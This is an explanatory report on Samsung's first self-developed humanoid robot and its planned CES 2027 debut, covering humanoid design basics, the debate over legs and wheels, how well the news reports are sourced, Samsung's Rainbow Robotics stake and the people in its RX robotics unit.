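# Samsung's First Humanoid Robot and Its Planned Debut at CES 2027

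## What is a humanoid robot, and why would a factory want one?

Samsung Electronics showed its board of directors a prototype humanoid robot in late November 2026 and plans to present it publicly in January 2027 at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas. Reuters attributed this news to one unnamed person in a story that AsiaOne published as *Samsung Electronics gears up for debut of its first humanoid robot* (2026). Samsung declined to comment.

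Samsung Electronics is a South Korean company that makes memory chips, phones, displays, televisions and home appliances. Its Device eXperience (DX) division sells the phones, televisions and appliances, and its Device Solutions division makes the chips. Samsung's new robotics unit reports to co-chief executive TM Roh, who also heads DX (Faisal, 2026, *Samsung Shows Its First Humanoid Robot to the Board*). Samsung SDI, which makes batteries, is an affiliate with its own shares, management and accounts, and Samsung Electronics owns only part of it. A battery deal between SDI and another robot maker is therefore no evidence about Samsung Electronics' own robot.

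CES, once short for Consumer Electronics Show, takes place every January, and the 2027 show runs from the 6th to the 9th. The Consumer Technology Association, an American industry body, organises it. Companies show new products there, as well as prototypes they may never sell. *South Korea brings AI into the physical world at CES 2026* (Byun, 2026) previewed robots from two Korean companies, with Hyundai giving a live demonstration of a humanoid and LG debuting a home robot. Samsung was expected to focus that year on AI in appliances, televisions and mobile devices.

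### The parts, and how they work together

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for the field's terms, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators and some autonomy that moves around, handles objects or positions them. A humanoid robot has a torso, two arms and usually two legs, so that it can work in places and with tools made for people. Some, called wheeled humanoids, have a rolling base instead of legs. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for an engineering study group, drew on data for more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The average machine was 163 cm tall and weighed 66 kg, about the size of a fairly small adult.

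Samsung has not yet shown its prototype in public, so the example here is a rival's robot, Atlas. It is made by Boston Dynamics, an American subsidiary of Hyundai Motor, and is larger than average. The company's sales sheet, *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), lists Atlas's height as 1.9 m and its weight as 90 kg. Cameras give the robot a 360-degree view, and touch sensors line its fingers and palms. A computer turns the sensor readings into commands for the actuators that move its limbs. Atlas can carry 30 kg for sustained periods and 50 kg briefly. Its battery lasts four hours, or two with heavy lifting.

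An actuator is the motor, gearing and electronics that move a joint. A car's electric window has a simple one, whose gears convert the motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow movement strong enough to lift the glass. A robot's elbow actuator works the same way but needs more control, because it must stop at any angle and regulate how hard the forearm pushes.

Engineers describe a humanoid robot's mobility by its degrees of freedom, each of which is one independent way a joint or mechanism can move. A hinged door has one, because it can only swing. A computer mouse on a desk has three, because it can slide forward and back, slide left and right, and rotate. A screwdriver in mid-air can move along three directions and turn about three axes, so it has six. Industrial arms therefore commonly have six joints, enough to bring a tool to a given point at a given angle. A humanoid needs about as many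 for each arm, and more for the legs, waist, neck and fingers. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom.

Robots usually turn sensor readings into movement through a series of programs, as Alberto Rodriguez, who directs the behaviour software for Atlas, explained in Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics*, a webinar from before Atlas went on sale. The software takes in camera pixels, touch readings and joint angles. It picks out points and outlines in the images, groups them into objects and places the objects on a map. Further programs then plan the movement in increasing detail. The first might select a goal, such as picking up a certain part. The next breaks the goal into a few steps, such as a reach and a grasp, and another computes the exact path of the arm. The software then outputs the torque (turning force) for each joint and the electric current for each motor. The joints move, the readings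 change, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

Rodriguez faults this design because any improvement to one block forces changes in many others, and because every new job needs experienced engineers to program it. Newer humanoids keep the same inputs and outputs but replace most of the middle layers with a neural network trained largely on human demonstrations.

Manipulation means grasping, moving, turning and placing objects with arms and hands, as in emptying a dishwasher. In-hand manipulation is the harder skill of turning or re-gripping an object with the fingers without putting it down, as people do when they turn a key in their fingers to point it at a lock. Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance, as a pilot on the ground flies a drone. An operator of Atlas wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and trackers on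 the operator's hands, torso and feet let the robot copy the operator's movements. Companies use teleoperation to collect training data and sometimes to run demonstrations, so a robot that moves well in front of an audience may be under a person's control.

### One assembly task and three machines

Rodriguez's team has chosen a car assembly task as a research goal for Atlas. A worker takes a bolt from a bowl with one hand, picks up a power driver with the other, fits the bolt into the driver and screws it into the underside of the car's roof, perhaps while bracing against the car's body for balance. Aya Durbin, who leads product strategy for Atlas, said in the same Boston Dynamics webinar that customers should begin with simple picking and placing, because driving screws in small spaces will take much longer to get right.

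An engineer using a fixed industrial arm would design the equipment around the task instead of imitating the worker. The arm would have a screwdriver in place of a hand, a feeder would deliver every bolt the same way round, and a fixture would hold every roof in the same position. With that equipment, the arm works faster and more precisely than a person, and it will keep doing so for years in a guarded cell with nobody near it.

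Specialised automation is harder to justify when the cars differ. Rodriguez roughly estimates that a modern plant makes about 1,000 cars a day, with five to ten models on one line, each in perhaps five trims and twenty colours. That makes roughly 500 to 1,000 versions, and each car has thousands of parts. Most bolts are presumably the same from one colour to the next, but enough parts vary that a special tool, feeder and fixture for each small job would cost more than they save. According to Rodriguez, this is why people still do so much of the work, even though the technology to automate many of the tasks already exists.

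A wheeled robot with two arms could install the bolt much as the worker does. It would roll up to the car, hold the bolt in one hand and the bolt driver in the other, and push upward. When the car model changes, the factory would keep the robot and change its software or training. The base must be broad and heavy enough to keep the robot from tipping over as it pushes against the roof, but it must still fit beside the car. The robot also cannot step over a door sill to reach a bolt from inside.

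With the same arms mounted on legs, the robot can, in principle, stand wherever the worker stands, but its whole body takes part in driving the bolt. Pushing up on the roof pushes the robot down and back, so its legs and waist have to shift in time to counter that force. If the feet correct a little late, the tip of the driver moves too. Fixed arms and wide wheeled bases largely avoid this problem.

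A buyer can't easily work out in advance whether a humanoid's flexibility is worth the money. Prather and Keller point out that a buyer can measure the return on an arm that sprays paint for eight hours, but a humanoid would do many jobs, each with a different value to its owner. They doubt that humanoids will replace conventional automation in jobs that need speed, precision or heavy lifting. On the assembly line, a humanoid is more likely to compete with workers who do manual jobs such as fitting bolts.

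Some early figures for that comparison come from SAIC-GM Powertrain, part of a Chinese carmaking venture. In July 2026, its head of intelligent equipment technology, Xu Xiaoshun, described a humanoid that loads battery cells on one of the company's production lines, as Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026) reported. The robot handles over 1,000 cells per shift, which is 80% of what a person manages. If the shift lasts eight hours, that is about one cell every half minute. The work is useful and spares someone an awkward repetitive movement, but it is a single simple task of the kind Durbin recommends starting with.

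### The argument over legs

A robot built roughly like a person can use the doors, stairs, benches, shelves and hand tools made for people, so a factory doesn't have to rebuild its plant to use one. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, made this argument in IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025). A companion article from IFR adds that most developed economies have lasting labour shortages, and that the human form could be an advantage to the extent that the surroundings suit the human body. Boston Dynamics likewise promises customers that Atlas can work at the stations and with the equipment their staff already use.

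The company also argues that a humanoid would lower its own costs, because a maker whose robot can go anywhere a person can does not have to design a new one each time a customer proposes a new job. Rodriguez thinks factories are a good first market because there are many of them and they can keep people away from the robot while it is still unproven. Factory tasks also vary so much that a robot able to assemble a car could do many other things.

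None of this shows that a factory robot needs legs today. Durbin, who has visited hundreds of sites, was "100%" certain that many do not need them, even though his company sells a legged robot. Factory floors are mostly flat, and on a flat floor legs add cost, complexity and the risk of a fall.

Rodriguez disputes the point about cost. A stable base that can move in any direction might have four wheels, each with one actuator to roll it and another to steer it, and perhaps one more actuator to raise the torso. Rodriguez considers that total of eight or nine close to the number in a pair of legs. This slightly understates the difference, since a humanoid's leg commonly has six joints, so a pair needs twelve actuators. The argument about weight is stronger, because a wheeled base that resists tipping is itself heavy. Fourier, a Chinese company, makes both wheeled and two-legged robots, so it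 has less reason to favour either. It told 李 (2026), in *具身智能的“形态之争”*, that wheeled robots are easier to put to work, have more manageable costs and cope better with heavy loads, while two-legged robots hold more promise for varied settings but remain expensive.

Falling is the more serious objection. A broad wheeled base stays upright with its power off, but a two-legged robot must constantly correct its balance and may collapse if the power fails. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argues in the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that size makes falls more dangerous. Mass grows with the cube of length, so a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and by his estimate its motors must use eight times the energy to steady it. In a fall, much of that energy goes into legs that swing freely and strike whatever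 is near. Brooks advises people to keep three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

Rodriguez replies that balancing has become an easy problem in the last few years, and that legs allow a slimmer body and quicker turns. But Rodriguez concedes that nobody yet knows how to certify a balancing robot as safe around people. The ISO standard meant to settle this, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots that balance on wheels as well as on legs, so a wheeled robot avoids the problem only if its base is stable without active balancing.

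Xu, who would be buying such machines rather than selling them, prefers wheeled humanoids for a transition. According to Gasgoo, Xu named stability and the time between breakdowns as the worst problems of two-legged models. Manufacturers seem to be moving the same way. 李 cites an industry alliance that counted 91 new humanoid models worldwide in the first half of 2026, of which 44 had wheels and 41 had two legs. Wheeled models outnumbered two-legged ones for the first time, though the figures cover launches and do not measure how many robots are at work.

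Even Atlas has a wheeled version, which jumps and spins through a full turn in a video Boston Dynamics released in November 2026 (The Korea Times, *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels*, 2026). The company called it a research platform and said it would not sell it, so the video doesn't suggest that the company is giving up on legs.

Brooks expects most of these machines to eventually have wheels instead of feet but still be called "humanoid". Xu said that new national standards in China already count both wheeled and legged robots as humanoid. A robot that a company calls humanoid may therefore not walk.

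For the bolt under the roof, the hands matter more than the choice of base, because they have to pick up a small part, turn it the right way round and fit it into a tool. Samsung appears to agree. AsiaOne reported that the person who spoke to Reuters said the company is concentrating on hand manipulation because a factory robot must grasp, turn and reposition objects reliably.

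## What has been reported about Samsung's robot, and how firmly is it known?

The Korean press reported Samsung's plan to bring a humanoid to CES four months before Reuters did. On 22 July 2026, a day after Samsung set up its RX (Robotics eXperience) unit to run its robotics work, Park Ji-eun of the South Korean news site iNews24 wrote in *삼성전자, 로봇 추격전 시동…첫 무대는 'CES 2027'* (박, 2026) that the company was preparing a demonstration model for the January show. Park attributed the plan to "the industry", a phrase Korean business reporters often use for unnamed sources, who may work for the company itself, a supplier or a rival. Park also suggested that Samsung was motivated by having shown no robots at CES 2026, where its rivals presented humanoids.

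Since then, the robot has reportedly performed in private demonstrations for Samsung's executives, chairman and board. As of 6 December, nearly everything published about it came from unnamed sources.

### Three private showings

The RX unit gave its first demonstration for executives in the summer. Money Today's *'Snap, Click' Samsung Robot Unveiled..No Tae-moon Inspects It Personally* described it on 10 August, again citing the industry. (The title, a machine translation from Korean, refers to co-chief executive TM Roh, who attended.) At Samsung's research campus in Seoul, the robot performed various movements and reportedly took photographs by operating a camera itself. This requires a hand to hold the camera still while one finger presses the button with the right force. The feat is hard to judge because Money Today doesn't report the type of camera, how many tries the robot needed or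 whether a person was controlling it remotely.

Chairman Lee Jae-yong visited the RX unit on 27 October, the fourth anniversary of his appointment, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자 이사회, CES 출격할 휴머노이드 점검…폴더블 기술 접목*, a report of 29 November. Two days later, 박 (2026), in *삼성·LG 휴머노이드 CES 출격…'일하는 로봇' 경쟁 본격화*, added that Lee had watched a demonstration and reportedly seemed pleased. His reaction, as described by unnamed people, is weak evidence about the robot itself.

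The board's visit is the best documented of the three. On Thursday 26 November, according to 박, directors spent about 90 minutes with the RX unit at the Seoul R&D Campus in Umyeon-dong. Board chair Shin Je-yoon and at least four other directors attended, along with Roh and the chief technology officer, Yoon Jang-hyun. The robot demonstrated full-body control, coordinating its limbs and trunk in one movement, and then handled objects precisely with its arms and hands. Samsung concentrated on the skills a factory would need rather than the dancing and tumbling that other makers like to show.

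One of the directors, Cho Hye-kyung, a Hansung University professor and former president of the Korea Robotics Society, reportedly asked at every stage what set Samsung's technology apart. 박's article does not include the answers. It says that after the visit, Samsung chose CES for the robot's first public appearance.

### How many sources are there?

Reuters published its story on Sunday 29 November, and AsiaOne had it online at 13:30 Seoul time. The news had come out in Korean more than three hours earlier, when 박 posted at 09:59 and the Korean agency Newspim published *삼성의 첫 휴머노이드 베일 벗는다…내년 CES 출격* (서, 2026) at 10:02. Reuters may have sent its story to subscribers before AsiaOne posted it, but 박 gives the length of the visit and the directors' names, which Reuters does not, so at least those details came from another source.

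Two competing newsrooms posted the same story three minutes apart on a Sunday morning, so they probably heard it from the same source, perhaps with an agreed release time. The reports also include the guest list and a director's questions, which someone in the room would know. "The industry" here most likely means somebody at Samsung or close to it. Such a person would know the facts, which makes the reports more believable, but they are also more one-sided because that person would want the robot to look good.

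Reuters' source asked for anonymity because Samsung had not yet unveiled the prototype. The source and 박 agree on the day of the board's visit, the place, Roh's presence and the kind of skills on display. Their agreement is good evidence that the visit happened, though both accounts could come from the same briefing.

Most of the English-language coverage repeats a Reuters report that relied on one unnamed person for news of the debut. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, ran the Reuters text under a Reuters byline and added no reporting of its own. TechSpot's *Samsung to showcase its first humanoid robot at CES in January* (2026) and *Samsung will reportedly reveal its first humanoid robot at CES* (Chen, 2026), from the technology site Engadget, rely on the same person. TechSpot's headline presents the debut as settled, while Engadget's keeps the word "reportedly". Engadget's subheading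 mentions only the new robotics division, which Reuters had also covered.

The claim also became more definite in later coverage. On 30 November, ZDNet Korea's *삼성도 뛰어든 휴머노이드 시장…로봇 시대 승자는 누구* (2026) reported that Samsung itself had announced the unveiling, although the company had declined to comment to Reuters.

The pictures published with these articles are another sign of how little material is available. The Express Tribune used a photo of a robot in a laboratory in Guangzhou, China, and AsiaOne used a Samsung logo. The Korean site Newsway ran an image made with ChatGPT and labelled it as such. None of these images shows what Samsung's robot looks like.

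### What Samsung has said on the record

Samsung has spoken openly about robots in general. On 1 March 2026, Samsung (2026) announced that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. Reuters reports that the company also said that month that it would introduce humanoids into production. *Samsung and LG Corp. Unveil Robotics Roadmaps Side by Side* (Song, 2026) reports that Samsung described a pilot line for robots in Gumi on its second-quarter earnings call, along with a plan to sell to businesses before consumers. In September, Kris Hauser, who heads the robotics lab at RX, spoke on the record about robots that might one day do housework and help older people.

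In these statements, Samsung commits to building humanoids but not to showing one in Las Vegas. None of the reports of the CES plan quotes a Samsung press release or a named Samsung employee confirming it. The closest is a remark by an anonymous company official in a 4 December story by Yonhap, South Korea's main news agency. The Korea Herald's *Samsung, LG to showcase humanoid robots at CES 2027 with different focus* (2026) carried that story, which says only that Samsung and LG are "expected" to unveil humanoids. The official's remark appears in a version from the Indian agency IANS, published as Free Press Journal's *Beyond Smartphones & Appliances! Samsung & LG Eye Humanoid Robot Debuts* (2026).

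LG has been much more open than Samsung. According to 박, it sent out invitations on 1 December to an event on 5 January, the day before CES begins, and they show its CLOiD robot standing on two legs. Anyone can check this against the invitation.

### One robot or two?

On 29 November, Reuters and 박 each wrote about only one humanoid. The next day, in the Newsway article *삼성·현대차·LG 휴머노이드 삼국지···공장 투입이 승부처*, 이 (2026) described two, HR for industrial work and HE for research and entertainment. Matei (2026) gave the same names that day in *Samsung may unveil its HE and HR next-gen robots at CES 2027*, on SamMobile, a site that follows Samsung products, but wrote only that the company "may" unveil them.

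Later reports disagree about how definite this is. On 1 December 박 wrote that Samsung would show two robots. Three days later the anonymous official said that Samsung "could potentially unveil both robots". The official's statement deserves more weight because it is more recent and comes from inside the company. Samsung seems likely to show one robot at CES and may show a second.

It is also unclear whether the reports all describe the same two robots. Yonhap's industry sources describe a fairly compact robot for complex tasks and a human-sized one that can exert more force. None of these reports identifies the larger machine as HR and the smaller one as HE, and that match is uncertain because a robot designed for complex tasks sounds more like an assembly worker than an entertainer. 박 reports that Samsung has yet to choose a name, so HR and HE may be internal labels that the company won't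 use at the show.

Two machines are in development, so a detail about "the robot" may be true of only one of them. Reuters mentions one prototype at the board's visit and does not identify it further. Neither Reuters nor 박 says whether it has legs or wheels. Full-body control suggests legs, but a wheeled robot with a bending waist also needs it.

The same uncertainty may explain why accounts of the hand conflict. In August, Money Today reported that Samsung was developing fingers pulled by tendons, while in November 박 described a drive unit connected directly at each joint. *Korean tech giants take different paths in humanoid robot race* (Nam, 2026) covers a Samsung patent application, published in October, that puts the actuators in the palm. Samsung may have changed the design or be trying several. The patent application is at least a public document, but companies apply for patents on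 many things they never build.

### The programme for Las Vegas

The Korea Daily's *Humanoid Robot Hands* (2026), dated 6 December, gives the most specific account of what visitors will see. It is also among the newest accounts, and summarises reporting by the South Korean newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. According to this account, the robot will screw in a light bulb, perform a "finger dance", and sort objects and hand them over. Samsung plans to ship it to the United States in mid-December, about three weeks before the show opens.

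The light bulb is the hardest of these tasks. The robot must line the base up with the socket, grip the glass firmly enough to turn it without breaking it, and follow the thread. The Korea Daily notes that T-Rex, an AI system from Nvidia and Panasonic, did relatively poorly at installing light bulbs despite strong results overall. How much the demonstration shows about the Samsung robot's fingers will depend on how it turns the bulb. People have to let go and regrip about every half turn because their wrists can't rotate further. A robot's wrist may be able to keep turning, in which case the fingers only have to hold on.

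The finger dance would show that the robot can move each of its five fingers separately, but not how well the hand grips, because it involves no object. In a handover, the robot has to notice that the person has taken hold before it lets go, and an audience can easily see if it lets go too early or too late.

Other details have been reported less directly. The Free Press Journal page includes a social media post in which SammyGuru, an account that follows Samsung, cites the Korean trade publication TheElec for the claim that the robot swaps its own battery packs. The Korea Daily also describes two packs that the robot can change itself.

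The table lists the main claims as they stood on 6 December.

| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung will show a humanoid at CES 2027 | AsiaOne (Reuters), 박, 서 | Likely. The sources are unnamed but consistent |
| The robot operated a camera in a summer demonstration | Money Today | Plausible, from unnamed industry sources |
| The board watched a demonstration on 26 November | AsiaOne (Reuters), 박 | Well supported. Only 박 gives the 90 minutes and the directors' names |
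| Samsung is developing a compact and a human-sized model | Free Press Journal (Yonhap) | Plausible. Other reports also count two but describe them differently |
| Both models will be at CES | 박, Free Press Journal | Open. 박 writes that they will be, a company official that they could be |
| The robot has a flexible display | 박, The Korea Daily | Plausible. 박 places it on the exterior and The Korea Daily on the face |
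| It will screw in a light bulb, move its fingers in a dance, and sort and hand over objects | The Korea Daily | Tentative. The account comes from JoongAng Ilbo, and Samsung can still change the programme |
| Samsung will ship it in mid-December | The Korea Daily | Tentative, from the same account |
| The robot has no name yet | 박 | Plausible. 이 and Matei give HR and HE, which may be working names |

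### What is missing

None of these reports gives a price, height, weight or walking speed. "Human-sized" is the closest they come to a measurement. Boston Dynamics publishes Atlas's height and weight, but Samsung may have good reason to wait, since a prototype's figures can change before the product goes on sale.

The reports describe what the robot did in front of executives and directors, but give no success rate, cycle time (how long one repetition of a task takes) or count of failed attempts. They also don't specify whether the robot acted on its own or an operator controlled it.

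## How did Samsung come to build a humanoid, and who runs the work?

Samsung's engineers were working on walking robots almost twenty years ago, although AsiaOne's headline on the Reuters story referred to Samsung's "first humanoid robot". In the 2000s the company helped develop Mahru, a two-legged research robot, with the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a state laboratory in Seoul. Samsung then built its own humanoid, Roboray, and its engineers published papers on it in the early 2010s, but the company sold neither robot. Most of Roboray's leg joints had torque sensors, so when a foot hit the floor too early, the leg could give way slightly instead of pushing on to its planned position.

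The robots Samsung showed to consumers were simpler. At CES 2020 it presented Ballie, a ball that rolls around the house. At CES 2021 it presented Bot Handy, a wheeled column with one arm, which loaded a dishwasher and poured wine in Samsung's film. Bot Handy never went on sale. In April 2025 Samsung announced that it would start selling Ballie that summer, but it missed that date and eventually cancelled the release, according to Asia Business Daily's *Why No Samsung Robots?* (2026).

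Neither Ballie nor Bot Handy has two arms, so neither counts as a humanoid. The new robot is the first humanoid of its own that Samsung has taken beyond research. 박, writing about the board's visit in November, worded the claim more carefully than the English headlines did, saying that Samsung will show its self-developed humanoid in public for the first time at CES. The word "self-developed" matters because a company that Samsung controls already sells a humanoid.

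### The stake in Rainbow Robotics

That company is Rainbow Robotics, founded in 2011 by researchers from KAIST, a leading Korean science and technology university. They had earlier built Hubo, Korea's first two-legged walking robot (Rainbow Robotics, 2025, *Samsung Electronics To Become Largest Shareholder in Rainbow Robotics*). Robotics & Automation News (2025) lists the company's products as collaborative arms (robot arms designed to work close to people), four-legged robots and dual-armed humanoids. Its best-known humanoid, RB-Y1, has two arms with seven joints each and a torso that can bend and rise, all on a wheeled base.

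Samsung bought its shares in three steps.

| Date | Samsung's stake afterwards | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 10.22% | 59 billion won |
| 15 March 2023 | 14.99% | 27.8 billion won |
| 31 December 2024 (announced) | 35% | 267.46 billion won |

Han Jong-hee, then Samsung's vice chairman and co-chief executive, told reporters to think of the first purchase as just acquiring shares, although he also called robots a new source of growth. Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Strengthens 'Robot' Focus... Buys More Shares in Rainbow Robotics* gives the terms of the second purchase. Samsung paid 30,400 won a share to six people, including Oh Jun-ho, then Rainbow's chief technology officer and largest shareholder. On the same day, it signed a call option that gave it the right to buy up to 8.55 million more shares from Oh and other main holders within six years. Using the whole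 option would have raised Samsung's stake to 59.94%.

At the end of 2024 Samsung used part of its option. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics becomes largest shareholder of South Korea's Rainbow Robotics* (2024) gives the price as 267 billion won, based on Rainbow's regulatory filing, and the fuller figure in the table comes from Verdict. Including the 2023 purchases, Samsung had now spent about 354 billion won, or roughly $240 million. New shares had already diluted its holding slightly, to 14.7%, so this purchase added about 20 percentage points. Samsung bought some 3.9 million shares at around 68,000 won each, more than twice the 2023 price, and used a little under half of the option. If the rest is still valid, Samsung could take a majority at any time until March 2029.

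Rainbow is now a consolidated subsidiary, so Samsung includes Rainbow's results in its own accounts. But other investors still owned almost two thirds of Rainbow after the deal, and its shares trade on Kosdaq, a Korean stock exchange for younger companies. Samsung can influence what Rainbow does, but it can't take Rainbow's technology without considering what those investors would get in return.

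The deal also brought Samsung Oh, an honorary professor at KAIST and the creator of Hubo. He retired from Rainbow to advise Samsung and run its new Future Robotics Office, which was to develop humanoids and other robots. A few days later, Samsung invited him to CES 2025, where he was due to look over the competition, Asia Business Daily reported in *Samsung Robot Future Leader Oh Junho Heads to Las Vegas, USA* (2025). At that point, Samsung seemed set to build a humanoid based on Rainbow's designs. The two companies had announced a plan to do so, with Samsung supplying the AI and software and Rainbow the robotics.

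By August 2026 the plan seemed to have shifted. An unnamed industry official told Money Today that Samsung was concentrating more on its own technology, despite having acquired Rainbow. This is a single source, but the remark is consistent with 박's description of the CES robot as self-developed. Samsung's chief financial officer, Park Soon-cheol, also told investors that the company was strengthening its ability to make core robot parts itself and to design parts for its own robots, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Launch a Robot Organization Directly Under the CEO* (2026).

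Korean reporters disagreed in July about what role this leaves for Rainbow. 고 (2026), in *삼성전자, 5년 공들인 로봇사업 본격화···통합 컨트롤타워 띄웠다(종합)*, expected Samsung to build its robot business on Rainbow and perhaps buy more companies. 이 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 분산된 로봇 역량 결집…삼성전자, 로봇 기반 AI 자율공장 전환 가속*, thought Rainbow would probably continue to supply collaborative arms and humanoids while Samsung developed its own robots separately. The second account fits the later reports better. The prototype may still contain Rainbow parts or know-how, but none of the reports establishes how much.

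### The investment in 1X, and a CES without robots

Samsung also has a small stake in a rival, 1X Technologies, which makes a humanoid for the home. Its venture capital arm, Samsung Next, joined a $100 million funding round for 1X in January 2024. Samsung has not disclosed how much it contributed. Money Today notes that OpenAI is another investor and that 1X is known for tendon-driven hands, in which cables pull the fingers. It says Samsung uses the same approach, but that is not evidence that the technology came from 1X. A minority investor gets some insight into a company's progress but usually no right to copy its designs.

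Samsung brought no robot to CES 2026, although it controlled Rainbow, owned a stake in 1X and had set up its Future Robotics Office a year earlier. Reporters asked Roh about this at a press conference in Las Vegas on 5 January. According to Asia Business Daily, Roh replied that Samsung has many factories of its own and was putting automation there first. He added that Samsung would deploy its robots in manufacturing and make them public once they reached a certain level.

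Taken literally, Roh's answer means the humanoid would start factory work before its public debut, or at least at the same time. Samsung now seems set to show the robot first, since no report of the CES plan describes it doing regular factory work. Roh may have meant only that Samsung would wait for a robot good enough for a factory. In that case, by showing the humanoid at CES, Samsung would in effect be claiming that it is nearly ready for one.

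### The RX unit

Samsung announced the RX unit on 21 July 2026. *삼성전자, 노태문 대표 직속 'RX사업추진실' 신설…로봇 사업 속도* (박, 2026) gives its Korean name, RX사업추진실, which English-language articles translate as "Business Office", "business division" or "Business Promotion Office". "Promotion" here translates 추진, which means driving a project forward rather than advertising it.

The unit brings responsibility for long-term strategy, core technology and commercialisation into one organisation. Samsung set it up without waiting for its usual year-end reorganisation, according to The Investor, a Korean business site. Roh explained in London the next day that Samsung had spent a long time on early research and investment in robots and wanted to make a proper start on turning them into a business, iNews24 reported.

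The Investor gives another reason: the weakness of Roh's DX division. Analysts estimated that its phone business might have made its first quarterly loss in the second quarter of 2026 because of high memory chip prices, and its televisions and appliances were losing ground to cheaper Chinese products. Samsung's chip business was earning record profits from the same high prices. The company therefore had money to invest, and its consumer division needed a new product.

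Money Today names three groups that Samsung merged into RX:

- the Future Robotics Office, which Oh had headed
- the Robot Center at Samsung Research, the company's central research organisation
- the Robotics Business Team, which dates from 2022 according to KED Global's *Samsung joins humanoid robots race with larger stake in Rainbow Robotics* (2024).

이's list of places where Samsung had been doing robot work leaves out the business team and adds Rainbow and the robot developers at Samsung's production technology institute. The two lists need not conflict, because 이 was describing how scattered the work had been, not who moved. Rainbow remains a separate company. It is unclear whether the production engineers joined RX, which matters because they know the problems of Samsung's own assembly lines best.

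The old arrangement let Samsung work on many kinds of robot, which 이 saw as an advantage, but it kept the company from acting quickly in a fast-changing market.

Samsung had already announced in December 2024 that its Future Robotics Office would report directly to the chief executive, but a year and a half later it decided that its robot work was still too scattered. The bigger changes in 2026 are that the research and business groups belong to one unit and that a chief executive runs it personally.

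The dates also show that RX did not build the prototype from scratch. Money Today reported the first demonstration for executives on 10 August, only 20 days after Samsung announced the unit. That is too little time to design and build a humanoid, so most of the work must have come from the older groups. Money Today names Hand Lab, a team within the Future Robotics Office, as the developer of the hand. RX's own contribution will be easier to see in what changes between that demonstration and CES.

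### Where the work happens

RX is based mainly at the Seoul R&D Campus in Umyeon-dong, in the south of the city, where Samsung is bringing its robotics staff together and adding laboratories. (The English version of the Money Today article puts the campus in Oryu-dong, apparently a machine-translation error.) Samsung is also setting up a data factory and a pilot production line in Gumi, a city in the south-east of the country where it makes smartphones.

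Accounts of the foreign sites differ. In July, Lee Gyu-lee (2026) wrote in *Samsung Electronics launches CEO-led robotics unit to drive future growth* that Samsung planned to establish research hubs in the United States, China and Japan. Financial News wrote on the same day that Samsung would "maintain" them. By late November, both Reuters and 박 described them as existing. Samsung may have opened new laboratories since July or given robotics work to research centres it already had, which would be quicker. None of these reports gives the size or task of any foreign site, so they are not evidence that Samsung has three large robot laboratories abroad.

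### The people

English-language articles spell the Korean names in several ways, so a reader could easily mistake one person for two. The table gives the names in Korean.

| Name | Korean | Other spellings | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| TM Roh | 노태문 | Roh Tae-moon, No Tae-moon, No Taemun | Co-chief executive, head of DX and of RX |
| Lee Dong-geon | 이동건 | Lee Dong-kun, Lee Dong-gun, Lee Dongkun | Head of RX's Robotics Strategy Team |
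| Kris Hauser | | | Head of the robotics lab at RX |
| Kim Hyun-jin | 김현진 | Kim Hyoun-jin | Professor at Seoul National University, recruited to RX |
| Kim Ui-gyeom | 김의겸 | Kim Ui-kyum, Kim Eui-gyeom | Professor at Ajou University, recruited to RX |
| Hyung Seung-yong | 형승용 | | Head of RX's Robotics Systems Group |
| Koo Dong-han | 구동한 | | Head of the Physical AI Lab |
| Oh Jun-ho | 오준호 | Oh Junho, Junho Oh | Former head of the Future Robotics Office, present role unclear |

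Some English-language reports misidentify the head of RX. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung creates a dedicated robotics division for future growth*, wrote that Lee Dong-geon would head RX, with Roh overseeing it. The Korean reports are clear that Roh heads the unit and that Lee runs only its strategy team. Roh is therefore both the head of RX and the chief executive it reports to directly.

Roh's background is in phones. Samsung's *Appointment of New Chief Executive Officer* (2025) lists senior posts in mobile product strategy and development from 2014 and leadership of the whole mobile business from 2020, but none in robotics. That experience is still relevant because a phone business has to turn prototypes into millions of identical, reliable products by a fixed date. It helps less in deciding whether a robotic hand that works in the laboratory is ready for a factory, so Roh depends on the specialists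 for that.

On 20 November Samsung made Choi Won-joon head of its mobile business in place of Roh, who kept the DX division and RX to concentrate on new businesses such as robots, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 전영현·박학규·노태문 유임…사장 승진 3명 모두 반도체[종합]*. The change is better evidence of Samsung's commitment than most statements about future growth, because the phone business had been Roh's main job for years. But he is still responsible for the whole consumer division as well as the robots.

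Lee Dong-geon, who draws up Samsung's long-term plan for robots, joined the company in May 2026 from Hyundai Motor Group, where he had been in charge of robotics strategy. Lee Gyu-lee's article gives the impression that he held the same job at Boston Dynamics, but 박, writing in Korean, states more precisely that he worked at Hyundai, where his responsibilities included Boston Dynamics' operating strategy. Lee Dong-geon knows how a large Korean manufacturer tried to turn an admired research company into a business, but he was not one of the engineers behind Atlas.

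Kim Hyun-jin, an aerospace engineer, works on guidance and control for autonomous robots and drones. Drones, like two-legged robots, fall unless their software keeps correcting them. Kim Ui-gyeom, a mechanical engineer, designs hands and grippers that can turn an object as well as hold it. According to The Investor, Samsung regards the hand as one of the hardest and most expensive problems in a humanoid, and has said that it can account for 17 to 31% of the parts cost. Samsung announced in July that both professors would join RX. In August, Money Today reported that Kim Ui-gyeom had yet to join, so his work probably had little influence on the robot that executives saw that summer.

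Hauser is the RX engineer who has spoken most openly to the international press. He has been a computer science professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where his research included motion planning, in which a robot calculates a path for its arm to reach a goal without hitting anything. He also led the university's team in an international competition for remotely operated robots.

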